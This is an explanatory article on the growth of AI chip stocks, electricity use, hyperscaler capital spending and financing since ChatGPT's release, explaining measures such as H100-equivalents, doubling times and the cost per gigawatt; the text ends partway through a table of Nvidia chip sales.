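# The growth of AI chips, electricity use and research staff since ChatGPT, and what it says about the pace of AI progress

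## Units, sources and the starting point in 2022

An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used for AI calculations. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, large buildings that supply them with electricity and cooling. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use the chips to create new models and to serve customers. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In the four years since, spending on AI hardware, the number of chips, the electricity they need and the staff of the frontier developers have all grown several times over. Accountants, engineers and electricity planners measure this growth in different units, which are easy to confuse.

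### What an AI chip does

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Running the model is called inference. A chip multiplies the numbers that represent the user's text by the weights, layer by layer, to predict the next token (a word or part of one). It repeats this process for each new token, using about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight in use.

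Training uses the same multiplications, plus more. The chips predict the next token in an existing text, measure the error, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed, and adjust every weight slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, over trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips share the work and exchange results as they go.

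Most of these multiplications can happen at the same time, and AI chips are specialized for doing them that way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists leading examples in its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). They include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the term "GPU" comes from the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s.

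That speed depends on the number format. A 32-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have learned to work with less precise numbers. Epoch AI reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left to shrink further. A figure in FLOP/s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the format. *Chip Specifications*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses 16-bit figures and puts Colossus, the 200,000-chip machine of Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The 8-bit figure would be about twice as high.

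### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips would treat a model from 2020 and one from 2025 as equals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of the chip figures in public debate, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 serves as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

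"Peak" here means the speed on the data sheet, except that Epoch AI halves speeds given "with sparsity". Nvidia usually advertises these speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some of the numbers. They are double the speeds that apply to most work.

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists both chip counts and H100e, and dividing one by the other gives the weight of each chip:

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
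|---|---|---|
| H20 (a reduced version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | 2.5 |

A million B200s thus count for eight times as much as a million A100s.

The conversion leaves out memory, among other things. The H200 has 141 GB of fast memory and the H100 has only 80 GB, yet each counts as one. Memory matters a lot for inference. Each second, an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory and perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, or about 590 operations per byte. A model with 8-bit weights needs only two operations per byte for each token, so a chip serving a single user would spend nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. The chip has to process around 300 tokens at once before its arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

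Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed also leaves out networking. H100s typically sit in servers of eight closely linked chips, while most Blackwell chips go into racks that link 72. The comparison also leaves out newer chips' speed in 4-bit formats, for which the H100 has no listed speed.

Together, these omissions can make a large difference. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* found that 72-chip Blackwell racks performed up to 55 times better than H100s when each user received 75 tokens per second, while the table above implies a gain of only 2.5 times. For the next version of the rack, the GB300, the gap reached 65 times when both sides used 8-bit numbers and 100 times when the newer chips switched to 4 bits, which suggests that the number format explains only a modest part of the gap. These are best cases, and other workloads would show smaller gains.

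Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. H100e is a better guide to training than to running models, because in training chips process many tokens together and arithmetic is more often the limit. It probably understates recent growth in how many users or agents the world's chips can serve.

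### Growth rates and doubling times

"Grew 3.3 times a year" means that each year's figure is 3.3 times that of the year before, an increase of 230%. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years it has grown by *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown by a factor of *g* = 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At 3.3, the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 1.194 = 0.58 years, or about seven months. The confidence interval gives doubling times of roughly six to eight months.

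| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 25 months | 4 times |
| 2 times | 12 months | 16 times |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 39 times |
| 3.3 times | 7 months | 119 times |

Seven months and nine months sound much alike, but over four years they differ by a factor of three.

The formula can also be used to check published figures. Epoch AI reports in its overview that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Pilz and colleagues found growth of 34% a year for whole AI supercomputers, which is between the two.

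### Stock and sales

The installed stock is all the AI chips in place on a given date, and sales are the chips added to it in a quarter or a year. A headline about "AI computing capacity" can refer to either, though they can move in opposite directions. If sales fell by half next year, for example, the stock would still grow.

If the stock of chips grows steadily by a factor of *g* each year, yearly sales grow at the same rate, and chips sold in the latest twelve months make up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock. At 3.3 times a year, that share is 70%, and chips from the latest two years make up 91%. Older chips are such a small share that Epoch AI can add up sales without subtracting retired chips and introduce little error.

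The delay between delivery and use matters more. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, but they may take months to come online. The *Methodology* for its data center database assumes three months between sale and use. With the total delivered growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, a three-month lag would leave the stock in operation about a quarter smaller than that total.

When the pace of growth changes, sales and total capacity grow at different rates. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew at roughly 6 times a year in 2023 and has grown at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Its figure of 3.3 times a year is an average over both periods. Epoch AI presents this figure as the growth of total capacity, but estimates it from a trend line through quarterly sales.

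### Power and energy

A gigawatt (GW) is a measure of power, the rate at which a site can draw electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy used over a period. Grid operators worry about gigawatts, since they must meet the highest demand of the year, while national energy statistics are usually in terawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses

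1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh

This figure is a maximum, because few sites run at full load all the time. At an average load of 70%, the same site would use 6.1 TWh. Colossus, which needed about 300 MW (0.3 GW) according to Pilz and colleagues, would use at most 2.6 TWh a year.

Power figures also differ in what they include. The lowest count only the chips, at the maximum power each can draw for long periods. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates IT power by multiplying chip power by about 1.74, a factor taken from the specifications of one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. It then estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies with very large cloud data centers, such as Google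 and Amazon) and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

If 100,000 chips draw 1,000 watts each, the chips alone use 100 MW. The IT power, which covers all the computing equipment, is 174 MW, and the whole facility needs 209 to 244 MW. A data center with 1 GW of facility power has about 710 to 830 MW of IT power, of which less than 500 MW goes to the chips. Companies often announce a number of gigawatts without saying whether they mean chip, IT or facility power.

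The last factor resembles power usage effectiveness (PUE), a common industry measure, but PUE is normally a yearly average of energy use. Google's PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI uses a higher value because a site needs enough power for the hottest days.

### Where the figures come from

The figures come from company accounts and statements, industry analysts' estimates, building and air-quality permits, satellite images and press reports. Epoch AI compiles most of them, and three of the supercomputer study's four authors list it as an affiliation. Agreement between two published figures is therefore often weaker confirmation than it looks. For chip sales, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is typically twice the bottom.

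### The industry in late 2022

When ChatGPT appeared, the standard AI chip was Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020. Its successor, the H100, had only just begun to ship. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales dates the first deliveries to October 2022 at the latest. Nvidia's data center division took in $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023.

The 2022 entries in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 770,000 Nvidia chips, or 269,000 H100e. The H100 made up 5% of those chips and 14% of their computing capacity. The stock at the end of that year was at least this large, because the total leaves out every chip Nvidia sold before 2022 and nearly all of Google's TPUs. At full load, the 770,000 chips would draw about 320 MW. For a rough estimate that includes the rest of the equipment and the buildings, Epoch AI suggests doubling the chips' power, which gives about 640 MW,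 or at most 5.6 TWh a year.

OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on a cluster of A100s whose size it did not publish. The usual figure, about 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days, comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which drew on unnamed sources. The figure is consistent with the 2.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations usually given for GPT-4. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 25,000 of them running for 95 days at a third of that speed, about what SemiAnalysis reported, would perform 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the units above, the cluster amounted to 7,900 H100e and needed around 20 MW, including its building. It equalled about 3% of the chips that Nvidia sold in 2022.

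SemiAnalysis put the cost of that run at about $63 million, assuming a price of $1 per chip per hour. OpenAI spent more than $400 million on computing and data in 2022, according to leaks cited in the *Report on Frontier Model Training*. If both numbers are roughly right, the final run of its best model took up less than a sixth of that spending, and the rest went to experiments, other models, data and serving users. OpenAI still had only a few hundred employees.

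Three years later, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one data center could repeat GPT-4's training run more than 20 times in a month. This capacity alone doesn't show that OpenAI or any other developer now makes discoveries 20 times as fast. Each further improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a developer with more chips still needs people, or AI systems, with ideas worth testing. The inputs to AI have plainly grown fast, and the question is whether that makes AI progress faster.

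## Spending on chips and data centers

The companies that buy the most AI chips publish their capital expenditure (capex) every quarter. Capex is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The investment company Vanguard charts the combined capex of five hyperscalers, which its strategist Baynes (2026) lists as Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

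| Year | Capex of the five companies | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (analysts' forecast in July) | $777 billion | +87% |

Spending dipped in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review of these accounts, Microsoft, then OpenAI's main partner, raised its capital spending by 45% that year, but Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut theirs. Google took more than a year to speed up its construction. If the forecast for 2026 is right, total spending that year will be five times what it was in 2023.

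Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX*, using company reports, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies spent $251 billion in all of 2024.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
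| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

In January these forecasts totaled about $640 billion. Only Microsoft cut its forecast in October, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity.

### What the figures count

Published totals for spending in 2025 differ widely. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gave $359 billion for the four largest spenders, while Platformonomics gave $416 billion for the same four. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gave nearly $500 billion for those four plus Oracle. Vanguard also gave $416 billion, but its total includes Oracle, so it does not agree with the Platformonomics estimate.

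Much of the disagreement comes from leases. Under a finance lease, a company gets servers or buildings for most of their working life and pays in installments, much like buying on credit. Microsoft counts the full value of new finance leases as capex, and they made up $29 billion of its $118 billion in 2025. Meta counts only the repayments, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases, as Epoch AI found in the companies' filings. Amazon's forecast of $220 billion covers cash spending only, while its quarterly figure in the table above includes finance leases.

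Epoch AI added cash purchases and new finance leases for all five companies to get a consistent series. The sum grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 66% to 78%), doubling about every 15 months. Computing capacity has grown faster because a dollar buys more of it each year.

These totals exclude operating leases, under which a company rents a data center much as it might rent an office, because the rent counts as a running cost. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that capex could increasingly understate investment as hyperscalers lease more. For example, Meta owns 20% of the $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana and will pay to use the site, so most of the construction cost stays out of its capex. The totals also leave out AI developers and smaller cloud companies.

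But a lot of capex has nothing to do with AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that Amazon's $220 billion pays for warehouse robots and satellites as well as data centers. In 2025, almost $40 billion of Amazon's capex went to businesses outside its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The companies don't disclose how much they spend on AI, but a rough estimate can assume that without the boom, the five hyperscalers would have kept spending $159 billion a year, as they did in 2022. AI would then account for 62% of Vanguard's total in 2025 and 80% in 2026. This method leaves out the AI spending already in the 2022 figure and counts growth in ordinary cloud business as AI spending, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

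Higher prices also push up spending totals without adding capacity. The financial data company FactSet (2026) expects hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers to roughly double to $380 billion in 2026, partly because memory has become more expensive. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that share, a 20% rise in memory prices raises the chip's component cost by about 13%.

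### Share of the US economy

National statistics provide another way to estimate spending on AI. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) took the share of GDP that American businesses spent on computers from 2015 to 2022, extended the trend to the present, and attributed all spending above it to AI. Juniewicz then added data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment.

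Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, by this method, spending on computing infrastructure of all kinds was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. The AI part alone was about 0.8% of GDP. This estimate is too high if companies also bought more ordinary computers than the old trend implies, and too low if they put off buying them to pay for AI.

Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, gets a higher figure by instead using the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure, which was about $150 billion in the same quarter, or 2% of US GDP. But this includes what they built abroad and Amazon's warehouses.

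Neither percentage measures how much AI adds to economic growth. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and the United States imports much of the hardware. Soto and colleagues found that in quarters when these imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment's contribution to GDP.

### The cost of one gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that AI data centers typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, $30 billion is for IT hardware, and the other $14 billion is for cooling and electrical equipment, the building, construction labor and land.

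A site with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.3 GW in total, so $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power works out to $34 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI's own figure for facility power is "closer to $30B". A developer could quote the cost either way for the same project. At $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders plan for 2026 would buy at most 17 GW, even if all of it went to AI data centers.

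Other estimates range from $35 billion to $60 billion:

| Source | Cost per gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein (2025) | $35 billion | Nvidia's Blackwell racks |
| Epoch AI (May 2026) | $38 billion | Blackwell racks, 1 GW of IT power |
| Epoch AI (2025) | $44 billion | Typical large site, 1 GW of IT power |
| Foxconn (2026) | up to $47 billion | Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin |
| Nvidia (2025) | $50–60 billion | Nvidia's statement to investors |

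The brokerage Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure is based on future chips, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* breaks down an estimate from Foxconn, which builds servers. Of the $47 billion, $32 billion is for up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. That leaves $15 billion for everything else, which is close to Epoch AI's split.

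Owning a gigawatt costs far more than running it. In its model from May 2026, Epoch AI put the total at $8.5 billion a year, of which only $0.9 billion goes to operating expenses such as electricity and staff. The rest is the up-front cost, converted into equal yearly payments that repay it with interest over the life of the equipment. For an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, each dollar spent requires a yearly payment of

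*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

Epoch AI counts a fraction of the upfront cost as each year's cost, using 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Hardware worth $30 billion thus costs $7.2 billion a year. With servers at 71% of full load and 14% overhead, the site uses 7.1 TWh of electricity a year, which costs about $0.6 billion at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The lifespan of the hardware affects the total much more than electricity does. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted only three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

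### Operating cash flow

Until about 2024, hyperscalers paid for almost all of this out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter.

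This happened on schedule. Free cash flow that quarter was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Together the four companies spent $26 billion more than they brought in. Oracle, the fifth company in Epoch AI's analysis, had already begun spending more than it brought in.

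Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative before the dates Epoch AI's trends implied: early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's result looks worse than the underlying trend because it paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and stocked up on TPUs to sell. Microsoft's looks better because late deliveries kept its capex about $5 billion below plan and its finance leases require little cash upfront. Over the full twelve months, the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

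A company can be highly profitable while spending more cash than it brings in. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever for the third quarter, 13.9%. Over the preceding twelve months, its operations brought in $168.3 billion, but its capex was $42.4 billion more than that, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Amazon pays for a server when it buys it, but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's assumed life. Alphabet assumes six years, so $60 billion of servers would lower its profits by $10 billion a year. If they lasted only three years, the cost would be $20 billion a year.

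Some investors, including Michael Burry, argue that a useful life of three or four years is more realistic. FactSet counters that rental rates and second-hand prices have held up well even for the A100 and H100, which are three to six years old. But FactSet also says this partly reflects today's chip shortage, so the evidence would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

### Debt, leases and long contracts

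The five hyperscalers issued about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Baynes. FactSet calculates that new debt equaled 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026. In June 2026 Alphabet also announced $84.75 billion of share sales, about half of it for general purposes such as AI capex. Four of the five companies have little debt relative to their earnings, but Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above speculative grade.

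Long contracts commit the companies to much larger sums. According to FactSet, the five hyperscalers have signed about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that do not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets. Alphabet alone has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in the coming years. Such contracts secure scarce capacity, but they also make it harder to cut spending if demand is lower than expected. Customers have also made long commitments to the hyperscalers, and Microsoft has $677 billion of signed business contracts still to fulfill, 73% more than a year earlier. FactSet warns that hyperscalers depend heavily on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

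These developers have far less cash than the hyperscalers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, most of it for chips.

Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The company uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

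Most of the lenders covered by Broadcom's guarantee receive 5.75% interest, while those without it receive 8.5%. The guarantee accounts for only part of this difference, because the covered lenders are also repaid first.

Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to bear part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. The loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that everything except the hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt.

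Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to slow the growth of computing capacity in the near term. Anthropic's case supports this for a developer whose revenue is rising very fast. Its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. But the arrangement depends on guarantors that sell the same technology, so a slump in demand for AI could hurt Anthropic, Broadcom, Google and the resale value of the chips at the same time.

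### Falling shares and rising cloud revenue

In October 2026 investors reacted badly to several of the companies' quarterly results. Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). A week later Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, the worst day in the company's history, and it lost $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading the same day. Microsoft's had risen about 4% after its results the evening before, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

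Capital spending was only part of the reason Alphabet's and Amazon's shares fell. Both companies missed analysts' forecasts, and growth in Google's search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12% in one quarter. Meta is a clearer case of investors reacting to spending, since its shares fell even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations.

In the same results, cloud revenue rose 39% to $46.0 billion at AWS, 48% to $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure and 103% to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, though part of Google's increase came from selling TPU systems. Their combined revenue grew 56% in a year, from about $71 billion to $110 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

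Cloud revenue is growing more slowly than capital spending. Some lag is normal, because a data center costs money for a year or more before it earns any. Meta faces more risk because it has no large cloud business and has to recover its spending mainly through advertising. S&P expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

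## How many AI chips exist and how the number is estimated

Much of this money goes to Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has sold, and most other designers disclose even less. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of chips from revenue. It splits each designer's revenue among the chip models on sale, divides each amount by the model's estimated price, converts the chips to H100e and adds up the results.

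### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's data center division earns revenue from compute (mainly chips and servers) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). Epoch AI uses only the compute revenue.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
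| 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first nine months (to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia did not publish the split for fiscal 2023, so Epoch AI assumed that compute made up 75%.

Fiscal 2025 makes a good simplified example. Software and cloud services brought in a few percent of the $102.3 billion, which leaves about $99.7 billion for hardware. Nvidia's comments to investors help to divide this sum. Its new Blackwell chips earned $11 billion, and the H20, the reduced version for China, earned about 13% of the total, or $13 billion. The remaining $75.7 billion came from H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI counts together. Dividing by Epoch AI's average prices gives the number of chips:

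| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.7 billion | $28,200 | 2.68 million | 1 | 2.68 million |
| H20 | $13.0 billion | $12,200 | 1.07 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 2.5 | 0.74 million |
| Total | $99.7 billion | | 4.05 million | | 3.58 million |

The result is close to Epoch AI's table, which lists 3.8 million Nvidia chips and 3.3 million H100e for calendar year 2024. Epoch AI's model works quarter by quarter and uses a range for each price instead of a single number. It draws random values from these ranges many times, then reports the median and a 90% interval.

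Prices are the least certain input. Reported prices for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a bare chip and others for a share of a complete server. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip server costs 38% more than its chips alone. If Epoch AI's average price is 10% too high, its chip count is 9% too low.

Nvidia has released one set of figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model directly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel, so the model's total in H100e is only about 7% below Huang's.

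The Hopper part of this check is weaker because it is not fully independent of Nvidia's figure. According to its changelog, Epoch AI fixed a bug in January 2026, found that the corrected model gave more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, and raised its price assumptions in response. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts implies $126 billion. Rounding may explain some of the difference.

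### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google has its TPUs made through Broadcom, which reports revenue from AI semiconductors. In Broadcom's fiscal 2024 this was $12.2 billion. Epoch AI takes out networking products and about $1 billion of sales to Meta, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. To get a price, it estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

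A TPU that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500 at a margin of 60%. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would mean prices from $10,000 to $14,300. For the same revenue, the lowest price implies 43% more chips than the highest.

The mix of chip versions matters even more for computing capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU model after experts said that Google switches production to new versions quickly. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated capacity by 36%.

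Epoch AI made a larger correction to its estimate of Amazon's chips. It had estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mainly from the size of the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, and was relatively confident that the number exceeded 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time.

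AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary processors together. It has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. To estimate how many chips that represents, Epoch AI spreads the revenue over the year and divides it by chip prices, such as $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X. Epoch AI had less information for 2025, and estimated that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of AMD's data center revenue in the second quarter.

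Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates to get 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, which may cover just the chips made entirely within China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes its unit sales. It sold 110,000 data center chips in 2025, which add less than 30,000 H100e.

Epoch AI leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras. It thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's capacity, but admits its research on most of these companies was shallow.

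An outside estimate of the market's value gives some support to the overall picture. TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026) put sales of AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while the entries in Epoch AI's table for that quarter add up to $51 billion. But Nvidia's published revenue makes up most of both totals, so their rough agreement is little evidence that the assumed price per chip is right.

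### The total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e, but that count included only part of the last quarter of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave about 20 million for the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier.

The total for September 2026 can be roughly estimated from sales in the last quarter of 2025, which were about 4.5 million H100e. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the rate since 2024, designers sold another 22 million H100e in the next three quarters, bringing the total to about 42 million. Growth of 2 times a year would give 39 million, and 3.3 times would give 45 million. Nvidia sold 269,000 H100e in all of 2022, an amount the industry sold in less than a week at the end of 2025.

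The 3.3 figure comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales:

ln *S* = *a* + *bt*

Here *S* is the capacity sold in a quarter and *t* is the time in years. A slope *b* of 1.19 means sales grow by a factor of *e*<sup>1.19</sup>, or 3.3, each year. The 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line, but not the uncertainty about prices and chip models. However, an error that stays the same over time, such as prices 20% too high in every year, would change the total without changing the growth rate, so the growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

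Growth has clearly slowed since the surge of 2023, so Li's figure for the latest year, 2.6 times, is below the average of 3.3. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, Blackwell's successor, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

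### More money, a larger share for chips, and better chips

Computing capacity can grow because companies invest more, because more of the investment goes to AI chips, or because each dollar buys more computation. Nvidia's sales, together with Vanguard's capex totals for the five hyperscalers, allow a rough split:

| Growth factor | 2022 to 2024, per year | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five hyperscalers | 1.23 | 1.73 |
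| Nvidia's data center revenue relative to that capex | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| H100e per dollar of Nvidia's revenue | 1.27 | 1.55 |
| Nvidia's sales in H100e (product of the three) | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Nvidia's data center revenue equaled 9% of the five companies' capital spending in 2022 and 48% in 2024. This ratio overstates the share of their budgets that went to Nvidia, because about half of Nvidia's revenue comes from other customers. But its rise suggests that most of the early growth came from a shift toward AI chips rather than larger budgets. In 2025 the ratio stayed at 48%, so growth came from higher spending and better chips.

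Computation per dollar rose unusually fast in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the long-run improvement is about 30% a year. The trend is similar for supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar rose about 26% a year.

Two changes explain why 2025 was better. Blackwell replaced Hopper, which cut the price of one H100e from about $25,000 to $15,000. Sales of the H20, which cost $80,000 per H100e ($12,000 for 0.15 H100e), also collapsed after the United States restricted its export in April. A gain of 55% is therefore unlikely to recur every year. The price of renting a GPU for an hour even rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was short.

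The number of physical chips has grown much more slowly than their capacity, as Epoch AI's table for Nvidia shows:

| Period | Nvidia chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.77 million | 0.27 million | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 1.29 million | 1.10 million | 0.85 |
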